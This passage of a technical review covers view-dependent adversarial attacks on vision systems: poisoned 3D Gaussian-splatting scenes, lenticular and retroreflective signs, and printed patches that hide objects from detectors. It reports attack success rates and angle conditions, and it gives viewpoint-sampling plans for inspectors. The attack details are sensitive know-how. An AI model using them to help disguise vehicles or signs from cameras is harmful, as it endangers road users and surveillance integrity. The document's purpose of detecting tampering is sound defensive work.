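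An attacker can also use several narrow viewing regions in the same scene. StealthAttack placed false objects in two, three and four views, 90° apart, and the average match stayed near 27 decibels. Hong and colleagues used up to five views with a slight loss of quality. A defender who finds one false view therefore shouldn't assume it is the only one.

### Repeat tests by other groups

Hong and colleagues ran the StealthAttack method as a baseline for their own. On Mip-NeRF 360, the attacked view scored 30.62 decibels, a little better than the 27.04 in the original paper, so the central result held up when another group tested it. The method did badly on synthetic objects, where the attacked view scored 28.68 with the Starry image and 17.77 with the Earth, and ordinary test views fell to about 17.7 with both. This failure is weaker evidence than the success, because researchers have little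 incentive to tune a rival method for a new kind of scene.

The results for IPA-NeRF on 3DGS agree less well. StealthAttack reports that its adaptation of the method scored 13.23 decibels on Mip-NeRF 360, no better than an untampered scene. Hong and colleagues' adaptation scored 19.44 decibels on the same dataset. The gap may come partly from the scoring, because the 13.23 figure covers only the pixels of the false object and the two groups used different false pictures. Both adaptations scored well below the methods designed for 3DGS.

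Hull and colleagues also reproduced StealthAttack and found that its reported running time omits a preparatory step, which took about two and a half hours per Mip-NeRF 360 scene. The attack is therefore slower than reported, but not impractical. These repeat tests all score images. CLOAK, DAGGER and ComplicitSplat come from one group, so most of the detector results that follow depend on that group's scenes and code.

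### How often detectors fail

Besides lacking an overhead baseline, the CLOAK paper gives no count for the 20 views from behind, where the car shows a stop sign.

ComplicitSplat's figures suggest that the missing baseline matters a lot. In its overhead test, YOLOv8 found the untouched car in only about 32% of views. If Hull and colleagues had only counted misses, as in the earlier paper, an attack that did nothing would have scored about 68%.

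ComplicitSplat's ASR avoids this problem because it counts only views in which the detector finds the untouched object. The table shows in how many of those views each detector no longer found the object after the attack.

| Detector | Car as grass | Car as road | Stop sign as clock | Stop sign as soccer ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 54 of 126 (43%) | 14 of 126 (11%) | 59 of 123 (48%) | 24 of 123 (20%) |
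| YOLOv5 | 77 of 119 (65%) | 37 of 119 (31%) | 58 of 120 (48%) | 48 of 120 (40%) |
| YOLOv8 | 49 of 50 (98%) | 50 of 50 (100%) | 68 of 117 (58%) | 56 of 117 (48%) |
| YOLOv11 | 53 of 92 (58%) | 75 of 92 (82%) | 72 of 114 (63%) | 59 of 114 (52%) |
| Faster R-CNN | 57 of 65 (88%) | 58 of 65 (89%) | 88 of 105 (84%) | 49 of 105 (47%) |
| DETR | 43 of 57 (75%) | 24 of 57 (42%) | 69 of 128 (54%) | 49 of 128 (38%) |
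| All six together | 333 of 509 (65.4%) | 258 of 509 (50.7%) | 414 of 707 (58.6%) | 285 of 707 (40.3%) |

Every detector lost detections in every test, at rates from 11% to 100%, so the bottom row is a poor guide to any particular detector. Lowering the SH degree didn't restore the lost detections, and on average neither did the two published defences that Hull and colleagues tried.

Part of the spread comes from the counting rule, which includes only views where the detector found the clean car. With the grass disguise, YOLOv8 lost the car in 49 views and YOLOv3 in 54, but their rates are 98% and 43%, mainly because YOLOv8 found the clean car in far fewer views. The totals also give more weight to detectors that find the clean car often, so YOLOv3 supplies a quarter of the 509 car views and YOLOv8 a tenth. A plain average of the six rates would be 71% for grass and 59% for road.

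Hull and colleagues attribute the differences between disguises to how strongly each one contrasts with a car. Grass looks very unlike a car, they argue, while a road texture leaves the car's outline visible. The totals across all six detectors fit this explanation, but YOLOv8, YOLOv11 and Faster R-CNN failed more often with road than with grass, YOLOv11 by a wide margin, so a defender can't safely rank disguises by how obvious they look to a person.

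Another weakness of the rule is that it starts from objects the detector already finds, so any change to the scene can only lower the count. A car detected with a score of 0.51 may drop below the threshold of 0.5 after a harmless refit. Running the same training with harmless edits would show how many losses to expect from this effect alone, but the paper has no such control. The effect is unlikely to explain a loss of 98%, but it could account for a good part of YOLOv3's 11% loss.

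The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 61% to 70% for the grass total. Hull and colleagues warn that this is probably too narrow, since cameras a few degrees apart record almost the same picture. The 509 views also repeat the same camera positions up to six times, once per detector. They all show a single tampered car, so the interval describes the uncertainty for that car and is little help in predicting how well the attack would work on another.

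### How far the detector results reach

The two main test cases have opposite weaknesses. The overhead disguise is easy to conceal from people on the ground, but its effect is harder to judge because the six detectors found even the untouched car in only 52.8% of views on average. They found the untouched stop sign in 82.5% of views on average, so the drop in detection there is more convincing. But the test cameras stand in an arc in front of the sign, where an inspector would look first.

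Hull and colleagues placed cameras at average heights from 12 to 30 metres above the car and averaged the AP@0.5 of the six detectors at each height. The grass disguise lowered the score at every height, by between 0.19 and 0.30. At 12 metres the clean score was only 0.22, which limited how far it could fall.

The attack was generally weaker on a scene made from photographs of a real blue car. YOLOv3's AP@0.5 fell from 0.82 to 0.70, compared with a fall from 0.79 to 0.49 on the computer-modelled car with the grass disguise. YOLOv11's fell from 0.63 to 0.44, but Faster R-CNN's fell from 0.41 to 0.01. One real car isn't enough to show that photographed scenes are harder to attack in general, but the strongest results may not apply to them. The largest drop in average detection was indoors, where detection of a chair disguised as flooring fell from 82.4% to 10.5%.

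The tampered scene was most effective at the positions the attacker had edited. Hull and colleagues compared the edited pictures with renders of the tampered scene from the same positions, using 23 to 30 views per detector. The edited pictures fooled every detector every time. The renders always fooled the four YOLO models, and they fooled Faster R-CNN in 97% of cases and DETR in 93%. The totals in the table are much lower, which suggests that the disguise weakens between the edited positions, although the page doesn't break down the results by distance from them.

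For the attacks that score image similarity, the best evidence about detectors is a small test in the supplement to Jiang and colleagues. They ran five detectors on one attacked view from each of four scenes, in which the false objects were people, hot dogs, a stop sign and a car. A count of their printed results shows that the detectors found the intended object 19 times out of 20 in the attacker's own pictures, but only 10 times out of 20 in the views that the NeRF rendered. In the rendered views, four of the five detectors found the stop sign, the most for any object, and one found the car, the fewest.

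The false content in those views looked slightly transparent, and detectors often still found the real objects behind it. In the scene with a bicycle, all five detectors still reported the bicycle. An illusion that a person can recognise can therefore fail to mislead a detector, and the reverse may also happen. The newer attacks have higher PSNR, so they could plausibly fool detectors more often, but PSNR alone isn't enough to show this.

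Hong and colleagues used editing software to remove an object from a poisoned scene that looked normal. Severe flaws then appeared in views that had been clean. This harms anyone who wants to edit the scene, but it could also reveal the tampering.

All the detectors in these studies process one image at a time. A vehicle or drone normally records video, and its software may follow an object from frame to frame or combine several cameras. Such a system might keep track of a car that goes undetected for a few frames but miss one that stays hidden throughout an overhead flight. Hull and colleagues leave tracking and closed-loop control, in which the system's decisions change what its cameras see next, to future research.

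The success rates for digital scenes also can't be used to estimate success on a physical car or sign. A renderer can make each Gaussian change colour with viewing angle in any way its coefficients allow, but paint and paper can do so only through how they reflect light.

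## Physical surfaces that change with the viewing angle

Matt paint looks nearly the same colour from every direction, so a real object needs a special structure to show one picture to a person and another to a camera. A layer of lenses over a print can do this. Materials that return light to its source and images that look right from only one place can have a similar effect. There is much less evidence that such surfaces mislead perception systems than there is for 3D scene files. Hull and colleagues didn't test a physical copy of a ComplicitSplat scene. The best-documented experiment with a surface that shows different pictures from different angles is the DARTS paper's 2018 test of lenticular signs.

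### Lenticular signs

A lenticular print has alternating narrow strips of two pictures under a sheet of long, thin lenses. Each lens covers one strip from each picture. An observer sees only the first strip from one angle and only the second from another, with the visible strip magnified to the full width of the lens. All the lenses switch at about the same angle, so the whole picture appears to change at once.

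Sitawarin and colleagues used lenses with a field of view of about 50°, which they call the full angle of observation, O. With two pictures, each is visible across about half of that field, or 25°. Beyond the field, a lens begins to show the strips under its neighbour, and the first picture reappears.

The attack relies on the driver and the car's camera looking at a road sign from different places. If the boundary between the two pictures falls between them, the driver may see a sign for a left turn while the camera records a speed limit. The paper gives a condition for success:

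O/4 ≤ |θ₁ − θ₂| ≤ O/2

The driver sees the sign from angle θ₁ and the camera sees it from θ₂. For a field of 50°, these angles have to differ by between 12.5° and 25°. These limits make sense if the attacker can't line up a boundary between pictures with the observers. Boundaries occur every 25°, so two observers 12.5° apart have an even chance of seeing different pictures, and observers 25° apart are certain to.

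To test this, Sitawarin and colleagues stuck three lenticular signs to an indoor surface and photographed them with a phone from 1.9 metres away, at three heights.

| Camera height | Viewing angle | First sign | Second sign | Third sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 8° | Speed limit 60 | Turn left | Turn right |
| 0.8 m | 25° | No passing | Speed limit 60 | Turn left |
| 0.5 m | 33° | No passing | Speed limit 60 | Turn left |

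Their software gave all nine sign images the labels in the table, each with a confidence of 1.0. It looked for circular shapes, then passed each one to a neural network that chose among 43 types of traffic sign. Current detectors work differently, but that matters less here than for most attacks. The camera records a clear picture of a real type of sign and the software identifies it correctly, so a more accurate classifier would give the same label.

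For the same reason, Sitawarin and colleagues consider adversarial training useless against lenticular signs. This defence trains a model on altered images with their correct labels. In the paper's digital tests, it cut the success rate of attacks using subtly altered traffic signs from 54.34% to 2.53%, but a lenticular sign has no subtle alteration for the model to learn to ignore.

The experiment does not show how sharply the picture changes. Its three camera positions establish only that the change happens somewhere between 8° and 25°. Near the angle where it happens, a lens can show parts of both strips and blend the pictures, but the experiment included no photos from there. It also used phone photos to represent both the driver's view and the camera's. The paper includes tests with a moving car, but those used flat printed signs.

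Five years later, lenticular signs were still unusual in this research. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) lists 19 attacks in a table, and only DARTS uses signs that look different from different angles. Most of the others alter the face of the sign or add stickers, shadows or similar marks to it.

### How far apart the driver and the camera are

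The angle between two observers, measured at the sign, depends on their separation s across the line of sight and their distance d from the sign:

angle = arctan(s / d)

A driver's eyes and a camera behind the windscreen might be half a metre apart. The table gives the angle between them at several distances, and the separation needed for the 12.5° minimum in DARTS.

| Distance from the sign | Angle for observers 0.5 m apart | Separation needed for 12.5° |
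|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.6° | 11.1 m |
| 20 m | 1.4° | 4.4 m |
| 10 m | 2.9° | 2.2 m |
| 5 m | 5.7° | 1.1 m |
| 2 m | 14.0° | 0.4 m |

At 20 metres, the driver and the camera are far too close together for the DARTS lens to reliably show them different pictures. If the boundary between pictures falls at random, the chance that it lies between the driver and the camera is 1.4/25, or about one in eighteen. At 5 metres, the chance is still less than one in four.

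Sitawarin and colleagues suggest mounting the sign at the driver's eye height on a flat road, which keeps the driver's vertical angle at zero as the car approaches, but the camera's angle still changes. If the camera is half a metre above or below the driver's eyes, it meets the paper's condition only between about 2.3 and 1.1 metres from the sign. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in less than a tenth of a second, so a camera recording 30 frames a second takes two or three pictures. A roadside sign may already be out of the camera's view by then.

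A surface that switched completely within about 1° could in principle separate the driver's eyes from the car's camera at 20 metres, but the boundary would have to fall in almost exactly the right place. If the surface separates them horizontally, a driver who keeps half a metre further towards the camera's side of the lane has their eyes where the camera was supposed to be. If it separates them by height, a 2.4% change in the road's gradient shifts both lines of sight by 1.4°, enough to put both on the same side of the boundary. Cars also differ in where the driver sits and where the camera is. The attack might work on some cars at some moments, but one sign seems unlikely to work on most passing traffic.

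Fixed surveillance cameras suit an attacker better because their viewing angle often differs much more from that of people nearby. Suppose a camera is 6 metres above the ground and 15 metres from an object, and the lenticular surface is 1 metre up. The camera views the surface from 18° above the horizontal, while a person at the same distance, with eyes 1.6 metres above the ground, views it from only 2° above. The difference of about 16° is within the range the DARTS lens needs, although Sitawarin and colleagues didn't test such an arrangement.

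The person looks down at the object more steeply as they approach. At 1.8 metres away, they look down at 18°, the same angle as the camera, and see the same picture if they are directly in line with the camera. An inspector who walks right up to an object may therefore find something that was hidden from further away.

### Surfaces that respond to a lamp or suit one viewpoint

A retroreflective surface sends light back towards its source. Road signs are retroreflective so that they look bright to a driver whose headlamps are shining on them. The brightness depends mainly on the angle, measured at the sign, between the lamp and the observer, and it usually falls steeply within the first degree or two. For a driver 50 metres from the sign, with eyes 0.6 metres above the headlamps, this angle is 0.7°. Someone standing 3 metres to the side of the car sees a much darker sign because the angle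 is 3.4°.

If only one of two areas is retroreflective, they can match in daylight and differ at night. A camera with a lamp beside its lens might then record a bright shape that a bystander can't see. A retroreflective area can look different to observers who are only a few degrees apart, an effect the DARTS lens produces poorly, but only its brightness changes, and only while the lamp is on. Moving the lamp also changes what a stationary camera records, so an inspector has to consider the positions of both the light and the camera.

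An anamorphic image is a distorted picture that looks correctly proportioned from only one place. Words painted on a road are an example. For a driver whose eyes are 1.2 metres above the ground, a marking 12 metres ahead appears squashed to about a tenth of its length, so road painters stretch the letters. From 6 metres away, the same letters look about twice as tall relative to their width, and from a bridge overhead they look much too long.

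An anamorphic image's proportions depend on distance as well as direction, so it works for a camera at a particular spot. Someone standing elsewhere may not recognise the picture but still sees an odd shape on the ground or wall, whereas a lenticular sign can look entirely ordinary.

3D printing can build small lenses, and the colours beneath them, into a curved object, so the lenticular effect isn't limited to flat signs. Each part of a curved surface faces a different way, so the colours under the lenses have to vary across the object for all of it to change at once. Adding more pictures narrows the strip each one gets under every lens, which leaves less room for detail.

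Optics explains all three effects, but showing that a detector would fail requires a test with a perception system, like the one Sitawarin and colleagues ran on their lenticular signs. Preferably, the camera would move during the test.

Bagley and colleagues mention earlier work in which a patch on a screen changed according to the viewing angle, which made the attack more robust. Unlike a surface that looks different from different angles, an ordinary screen does this by replacing one picture with another, so all viewers see the same picture at any given moment. A second camera would therefore also record the adversarial pattern, though perhaps from an angle at which it has less effect.

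### How printed patches perform from the side

The view dependence of ordinary printed patches is accidental, and it often helps a defender who has a second camera.

Tarchoun, Alouani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks in a Multi-view Setting*, measured how viewing angle affects patches that hide people from YOLOv2, an early version of the YOLO detector. They pasted each patch digitally, rather than printing it, into photographs taken from a reference direction, then warped it to fit photographs taken from other directions. Their own photographs show 18 people from seven angles and two distances, or 36 pictures per angle. Without a patch, the detector found everyone. The table gives recall, the share of people the detector still found with a patch in place, so a low figure means the patch worked.

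| Angle from the reference view | Patch trained on the reference view | Patch trained on two views |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 38.89% | 27.78% |
| 30° to one side | 91.67% | 100.00% |
| 30° to the other side | 92.86% | 96.43% |
| 60° to the first side | 75.00% | 72.22% |
| 60° to the other side | 92.86% | 82.14% |
| 85° to the first side | 70.59% | 64.71% |
| 85° to the other side | 83.33% | 83.33% |

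Moving 30° to either side removed most of the effect. A flat patch still appears 87% as wide at that angle as it does head-on, so the loss of pixels can't fully explain the drop. At 60° it appears only half as wide, yet on one side it hid more people than at 30°. Some of this unevenness may be chance, because there were so few pictures per angle, and the digital warping may also have contributed.

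Tarchoun and colleagues recommend that attackers include several views in training, but the results for their second patch give little support for this. Its training included the view 30° to the first side, and it hid nobody in that view.

They also tested a patch on Wildtrack, a public dataset in which seven cameras film the same pedestrians. The patch cut the detector's recall from 17.35% to 1.04% in one camera's view, but only from 22.97% to 20.85% in another. The effect can therefore differ greatly between cameras in a real scene, but the detector did poorly on this scene even without a patch, finding fewer than half the people in every view.

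Attackers have since made flat patches work better from the side. Ji and colleagues printed patches designed to make a detector report a stop sign, and photographed them beside a road from 15 angles between 70° on one side and 70° on the other. They tested 25 patches per method, giving 375 combinations of patch and angle for each. They made the patches with text-to-image generators. Asking the generator for a design that worked from many angles made the results worse, so they trained a new "word" for it, using feedback from the detector YOLOv5.

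Adding this word raised the average success rate across all angles and five detectors from 28.37% to 51.75% for one existing method, and from 22.72% to 65.86% for another. The better method's success rate ranged from 27.73% against YOLOv3 to 89.60% against RT-DETR, a newer transformer-based model. An older kind of patch, made by adjusting pixels directly, never succeeded outdoors.

These averages don't show at which angles the patches failed. The training and the reported outdoor tests varied the angle only horizontally, and Ji and colleagues list vertical viewpoints among the limitations. Their figures therefore don't predict what a camera mounted much higher or lower would record.

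In another of their tests, patches they optimised pixel by pixel worked well at the angles and on the detectors used in training, but poorly at other angles and on other detectors. An attacker who tunes a patch for one known camera may therefore unintentionally produce one that fails elsewhere.

In a laboratory, Bagley and colleagues attached a screen showing a patch to life-sized cardboard figures and moved the viewpoint up to 45° sideways and 20° up or down. They expected the patch to hide the figures best from straight ahead and steadily less well towards the sides. The results followed that pattern only roughly, and the patches sometimes still worked at the most extreme angles tested. They also tested a black screen and a screen of random noise, so the screen alone doesn't explain the effect.

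A screen gives off its own light, and its contrast can change with the viewing angle, so these results may not carry over exactly to paper. In less controlled tests with real people, the patches usually failed when the person turned or moved to the side. Bagley and colleagues also ran physical tests of the patches on detectors other than the one used in training, and describe those results as too weak to report.

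A second camera therefore often helps against a printed patch, because it may find the person or reject the false sign. It can still fail, since Yuan and Zhang's printed patches often worked even from beyond 45°.

### What an inspector can look for

A lenticular surface usually has fine parallel ribs, which an inspector may see in light from the side or feel with a fingertip. Other lens arrays can have small bumps instead. The ribs are too fine to see from a distance, so the inspector needs to be close or use a zoom lens.

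The next test is to watch the surface while moving a short way sideways. At 2 metres from the surface, moving 0.9 metres changes the viewing angle by about 25°, enough to switch pictures with a lens like the one in DARTS. At 20 metres, the same change would take more than 9 metres of movement. The inspector should also crouch and stand up, because parallel ribs change the picture only when the viewer moves across them. The DARTS signs switched with camera height, so a sideways step alone might not have revealed the second picture.

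Moving slowly helps too. A normal flat sign becomes narrower as the viewer moves round it, but keeps the same symbols. A lenticular sign may blur, show two symbols at once or jump from one to the other. If the ribs run vertically, the inspector's eyes can also see different pictures, because eyes 6.5 cm apart view a surface 50 cm away from angles that differ by about 7°. This can make the image shimmer or seem hard to focus on.

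To check for retroreflection, the inspector can stand about 5 metres from the surface in a fairly dark place and hold a lamp beside their eyes, then at arm's length to the side. Moving the lamp 0.6 metres changes its angle from the eyes by about 7°, which should make a retroreflective area much darker. A bright spot on ordinary gloss usually slides across the surface as the lamp moves. If the system's camera has an infrared lamp, a visible-light lamp may not reproduce what the camera records, so the inspector should look at the camera's own images with its lamp on.

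A shape that appears on a road sign under the lamp and doesn't match the sign in daylight deserves attention. A brightness change alone isn't suspicious, since most road signs are meant to be retroreflective. Lenticular prints have ordinary uses in advertising and packaging, so ribs on a poster are less suspicious than ribs on a traffic sign, which doesn't need to show two pictures.

None of these tests finds an anamorphic image, which can be plain paint on a plain surface. The inspector can look for shapes stretched in one direction, especially if they point towards a camera, and then check how they look from the camera's position and height.

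## Choosing the viewpoints for an inspection

An inspection can reveal view-dependent camouflage only if it includes at least one angle from which the adversarial appearance is visible. Many ordinary inspections include no such angle, because people and software tend to view objects from the same limited range of directions. An inspector can do better by choosing the viewing directions in advance, starting with the ones the deployed system will use.

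### Where people and software usually look

People walk around an object, but their height limits the angles they see it from. Ding and Chen (2020), in *Towards Mesh Saliency Detection in 6 Degrees of Freedom*, recorded how 21 people looked at 32 virtual objects through a headset. Each object appeared for 10 seconds in the middle of a room, 1.5 metres above the floor, and participants could walk freely. Their head positions were spread evenly around the objects. But someone standing 1.5 metres away with their eyes 1.6 metres above the floor sees the object from only about 4° above the horizontal. Their eyes would have to be 4.1 metres above the floor to see it from within 30° of the vertical from that spot.

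One person probably covers fewer angles than these results suggest. Ding and Chen divided the participants among three starting points to encourage viewing from all sides, and the even spread of viewpoints comes from the whole group. The participants also had no task, so someone looking for faults might behave differently.

A second inspector may add less than expected. Ding and Chen compared where people's eyes rested on four of the objects and found that two people's gaze patterns were more alike when they viewed the same object than when they viewed different ones. Two inspectors without a plan may therefore examine and skip the same parts.

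Software previews have similar limits. *Model-viewer* displays 3D models on web pages. According to its documentation, *Easily display interactive 3D models on the web & in AR*, the camera starts 75° from the vertical by default, or 15° above the horizontal. If the page's author turns on automatic rotation, the model turns about its vertical axis roughly once a minute while the camera stays at the same height. Visitors won't see the model from above unless they drag it.

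Some sites let the supplier limit the directions from which visitors can view a model. Sketchfab's *Camera Limits*, a help page from a site for sharing 3D models, explains how paying members can restrict the camera. In its example, visitors can't look at the model from below or zoom beyond set distances. A supplier may have a harmless reason for this, such as an unfinished underside, but a dishonest one could use the same setting to keep visitors out of the target region. An inspector should open the model in Sketchfab's Inspector, which overrides the limits.

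The system in *Markerless Multi-Modal Autonomous Robotic Inspection of Large Space Structures* (2026) places viewpoints around a structure and points the camera at its centre. In simulation the viewpoints can cover the full perimeter, but in the laboratory the fixed robot arm could reach only a frontal sector. An inspector should therefore check which of the planned views the equipment captured.

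### Why good test scores don't help

Developers usually test a reconstructed scene by holding back some of the photographs and comparing them with rendered views. The test photographs therefore tend to come from much the same positions as the training photographs. If the supplier altered all the overhead photographs, the ones held back also show road where the car should be, so the tampered scene matches them and scores well.

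View synthesis researchers have also criticised this kind of test, in their case because it reveals little about unfamiliar viewpoints. According to *Long-Term Photometric Consistent Novel View Synthesis with Diffusion Models* (2023), earlier work on two common datasets tested only along the recorded camera paths. The paper added three paths, including one that rises and falls over a semicircle, a movement rare in one of the datasets. *Ray Priors through Reprojection* (2022) made a standard test harder by sorting 300 pictures of each object by camera height, training on the lowest 100 and testing on the other 200.

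An inspector can also check views far from those in the original photographs, but has to expect accidental flaws there. *SplatFormer* (2024) fitted scenes to pictures taken from no more than 10° or 20° above the horizontal, then tested them from 70° to 90°. The scores were better with the 20° limit because those pictures were slightly closer to the test views. A poor overhead view may therefore mean only that nobody photographed the object from above.

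Average image-quality scores, like average detection rates, can hide a narrow target region. If 198 test views score 30 decibels against their reference pictures and two views inside the target region score 13, the average is 29.83. The inspector therefore needs to keep the score and direction of every view.

### How many views a random search needs

The calculations in the rest of this section are geometric illustrations, not measurements of how often inspectors succeed. A view counts as a hit if the camera is inside the target region, even if nobody recognises the content as false.

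Suppose an inspector can view an object from any direction above the horizon. These directions form a hemisphere, which has an area of 2π if its radius is 1. A cone of half-angle δ cuts out a cap with an area of 2π(1 − cos δ). If the whole cone lies above the horizon, its share of the hemisphere is

share = 1 − cos δ

One random view therefore misses the cone with probability cos δ, and N independent random views all miss it with probability

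(cos δ)^N

For a 95% chance of at least one hit, the probability that all N viewpoints miss, (cos δ)^N, must be at most 0.05, so N must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(cos δ).

| Half-angle of the target region | Share of the hemisphere | Random views for a 95% chance of a hit | Fewest views in an even grid, by area alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 13.4% | 21 | 8 |
| 10° | 1.5% | 196 | 66 |
| 5° | 0.4% | 786 | 263 |

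Halving the angle between neighboring views roughly quadruples the number of views. An inspection may need closely spaced views because placing and blocking Gaussians can confine a change in appearance to a far narrower range of angles than spherical harmonics (SH) alone can. In the StealthAttack example, most of the change lay within about 5°.

The formula assumes that the whole cone is above the horizon. If the cone is centred on the horizon, only half of it is above, and the number of random views needed for a 30° region rises from 21 to 44. This could easily happen with a false sign meant for a camera at road level. Several target regions in one scene make it easier to find at least one of them. Four separate 5° regions cover about the same area as one 10° region, so about 196 views give a 95% chance of hitting at least one of the four, but not of finding them all.

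The random views also have to be spread evenly over the area of the hemisphere. If an inspector picks the camera's angle above the horizon at random between 0° and 90°, too many views will be near the top. About 11% will be within 10° of the vertical, which is only 1.5% of the hemisphere's area, while directions near the horizon will get about a third fewer views than in an even spread. The inspector can get an even spread by picking the camera's height at random between zero and the hemisphere's radius, and separately picking a random compass direction.

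### Why walking around isn't enough

Taking more pictures doesn't help if they are all taken from the wrong height. Suppose an inspector circles a point on a car's bonnet, staying 3 metres away horizontally and holding the camera at eye level. If the camera is 1.6 metres above the ground and the bonnet is at 0.9 metres, every picture shows that point from 77° off the vertical. Whether the inspector takes 36 pictures or 3,600, none will show it from within 30° of the vertical. At that distance, the camera would have to be at least 5.2 metres above the bonnet to do so.

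Even a continuous video from this circuit captures only some target regions. The camera stays 13° above the horizontal, so it enters a 10° region only if the region's centre is at an elevation between 3° and 23°. That band covers about a third of the hemisphere.

Hull and colleagues write that a car that looks wrong only from above would seem completely normal to someone walking around it, although they didn't test this with people. Someone walking behind the car they built for CLOAK might see the stop sign.

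A better choice of directions would have easily exposed that car. Of the 210 camera positions that Hull and colleagues used, 100 had altered pictures. Five positions picked at random would have a 96% chance of including at least one of these. A few well-spread views, including one from overhead and one from behind, would also have exposed the car.

### Grids and random positions

An even grid needs fewer views than a random search because random views repeat some directions and miss others. To guarantee a hit on any 10° region centred above the horizon, the inspector has to place views so that no direction above the horizon is more than 10° from the nearest view. Each view then covers a 10° cap. The hemisphere has the area of about 66 caps, but circles have to overlap to cover a surface. On a flat surface, even the best arrangement needs about 21% more circles than the area alone would require,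 which raises the number to about 80. The edge of the hemisphere adds a few more, because some caps there extend below the horizon.

The edge of the hemisphere matters more for a coarse grid. A simple layout that puts every direction above the horizon within 30° of a view has 13 views, although eight 30° caps have enough area to cover the hemisphere. Four of the views are 28° from the vertical and nine are 68° from it, equally spaced around each ring.

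A grid with a fixed step in both angles wastes views near the top, where the rings are smaller. With a 10° step, the grid has nine rings of 36 views, or 324 in total, although four views would be enough for the top ring. Matching the number of views in each ring to its circumference reduces the total to 211 with about the same spacing.

The guarantee covers only regions at least as wide as the inspector designed for. A 5° region fits between the views of a 10° grid, and an attacker who knows the grid can put it there. Random positions are harder to anticipate but leave larger gaps by chance. A randomly rotated grid has most of the advantages of both. The inspector lays out an even grid over the whole sphere, rotates it randomly in three dimensions and uses the views above the horizon. The inspector can also move views from just below the horizon up to it, so that the lowest directions aren't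 neglected.

With 80 views and a random offset, the chance of hitting a 5° region well above the horizon is about 30%. The chance would be 26% with 80 independent random views, and zero with a fixed grid if the attacker had placed the region between its views. Choosing a new offset for each inspection raises the chance to about 66% after three inspections.

Even if a grid guarantees a view inside the target region, that view can be right at the edge, where the false appearance may have faded. An inspector worried about a 10° region might therefore design the grid for 5°, which requires about 320 views instead of 80.

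### Starting from the directions the system will use

The inspector should cover the directions used by the deployed system's cameras first, and more densely than other directions. Camouflage can affect the system only if it is visible from at least one of these directions, and a general search takes many of its views from directions that no camera in the system will ever use.

If a drone sees cars only from directions between straight overhead and 45° off the vertical, the inspection can be limited to that range, which covers 29% of the hemisphere. For a 10° target region wholly within the range, 57 random views give a 95% chance that at least one lands in the region, compared with 196 views over the whole hemisphere. A person at ground level cannot get any of these views, so inspecting a physical car requires a drone, a ladder or a balcony.

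A fixed roadside camera sees a car from far fewer directions. Suppose it is 6 metres above the ground and 8 metres to the side of the lane, and it records approaching cars from 40 metres down to 15 metres along the road. Seen from a point on the car 1 metre above the ground, the camera rises from 7° to 16° above the horizontal and moves from 11° to 28° to one side of straight ahead. This path is 19° long, so ten views about 2° apart would hit even a 1° region centred on it. Cars don't all follow the same line, so the inspector should add a row of views on each side.

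Viewpoints are easiest to choose when a simulator replays a fixed route through a scene file, because the inspector can use the exact positions to render every frame the detector will receive.

The planned directions also need a margin, because wind can push a drone off course and a maintenance crew may remount a camera at a different height. After the main directions, the rest of the hemisphere is still worth checking on a coarser grid, since the owner may later use the system differently. False content in an unused direction is also a reason to distrust the supplier.

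*A Bayesian Approach for Task-Specific Next-Best-View Selection with Uncertain Geometry* (2026) offers some support for choosing views to suit the task. Views selected this way consistently gave better results than views from cameras placed as far as possible from the earlier ones, aimed where the shape was least certain, or chosen at random. None of the tasks was a search for camouflage, so the results don't show how much an inspector would gain.

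### Planning views around a real object

A hemisphere of directions is a simplification, because a wall may block some views and one part of an object may hide another. Engineers who plan drone inspections have methods for this. Khalid and Yeum (2026), in *Ground Sample Distance Constrained k-Coverage Viewpoint Planning via Set Multi-Cover Formulation*, divide the surface of a known 3D shape into small patches and aim to see every patch from at least k viewpoints, using as few viewpoints as possible.

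1. The program places a candidate viewpoint straight out from each patch, at a distance that gives enough detail.
2. It works out which patches each candidate can see. A patch counts only if it is near enough, within the camera's field of view, not too oblique and not behind something else.
3. If fewer than k candidates can see a patch, the program adds tilted viewpoints around it.
4. It then selects viewpoints one at a time, favouring those that show patches with many views still missing and few candidates left.
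5. Finally, it removes any viewpoint that the others make unnecessary.

The weight of a patch in the fourth step is

weight = e^(−s) × (r/k)²

where r is the number of views the patch still needs, and s is the number of remaining candidates beyond those r. Suppose k is 2. A patch that needs two more views and has only two candidates left gets a weight of 1. A patch that needs one more view and has four candidates left gets 0.012, so the program deals with the first patch much sooner.

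Khalid and Yeum tested this method on two structures, where it needed 3% to 16% more viewpoints than an exact optimisation method. They also explain why the usual rule for aerial photographs, an overlap of 60% to 80% between neighbouring pictures, doesn't guarantee that every patch is seen. In the ideal case, this overlap means a point on the ground appears in 2.5 to 5 successive pictures, but the rule doesn't involve checking individual patches, and complicated shapes can hide some of them.

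Counting views isn't enough to check for camouflage. Five pictures of a bonnet from almost the same direction satisfy k = 5 but don't show how it looks from other directions. The method also rules out oblique views, although a roadside camera may capture the bonnet only at a shallow angle. An inspector can adapt the method by dividing the directions into groups and requiring a view of each patch from every group that could matter. If something blocks a patch from one of these directions, the inspector should record the gap instead of substituting a view from another direction.

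Full-view coverage is closer to what an inspector needs. *Achieving full-view coverage in camera sensor networks* defines an object as covered only if, whichever way it faces, some camera views it from within a set angle of that direction. For directions in a horizontal plane and a limit of 30°, this takes six evenly spaced cameras.

Other planners use next-best-view selection, choosing each view after seeing the results of the last one. *Low Resolution Next Best View for Robot Packing* (2025) notes that some methods sample viewpoints on a sphere around the object, which requires knowing the object's position and size. *AURORA* (2026), a method for reconstructing an object in a robot's hand, scores each direction by multiplying the uncertainty there by the distance from the surfaces already recorded. *Coverage Optimization for Camera View Selection* (2026) selects views by how much new geometry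 they cover. Its reconstructions were better than those from random views or from a method that estimates statistically how much each new picture would add.

These planners are designed to improve the reconstruction, and uncertainty may be an unreliable guide to tampering. If an attacker supplied many consistent false pictures, the reconstruction may have low uncertainty where its content is false, and the planner would be unlikely to choose more views of that area. Spreading the views by direction avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the scene file contains.

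### Distance, resolution, field of view and light

Two cameras in the same direction can still record very different pictures. Engineers describe the level of detail by the ground sample distance (GSD), the width of surface that one pixel covers. Khalid and Yeum calculate it as

GSD = 2R tan(F/2) / (w cos α)

where R is the distance to the surface, F is the camera's horizontal field of view, w is the width of the picture in pixels and α is the angle between the line of sight and a line straight out from the surface.

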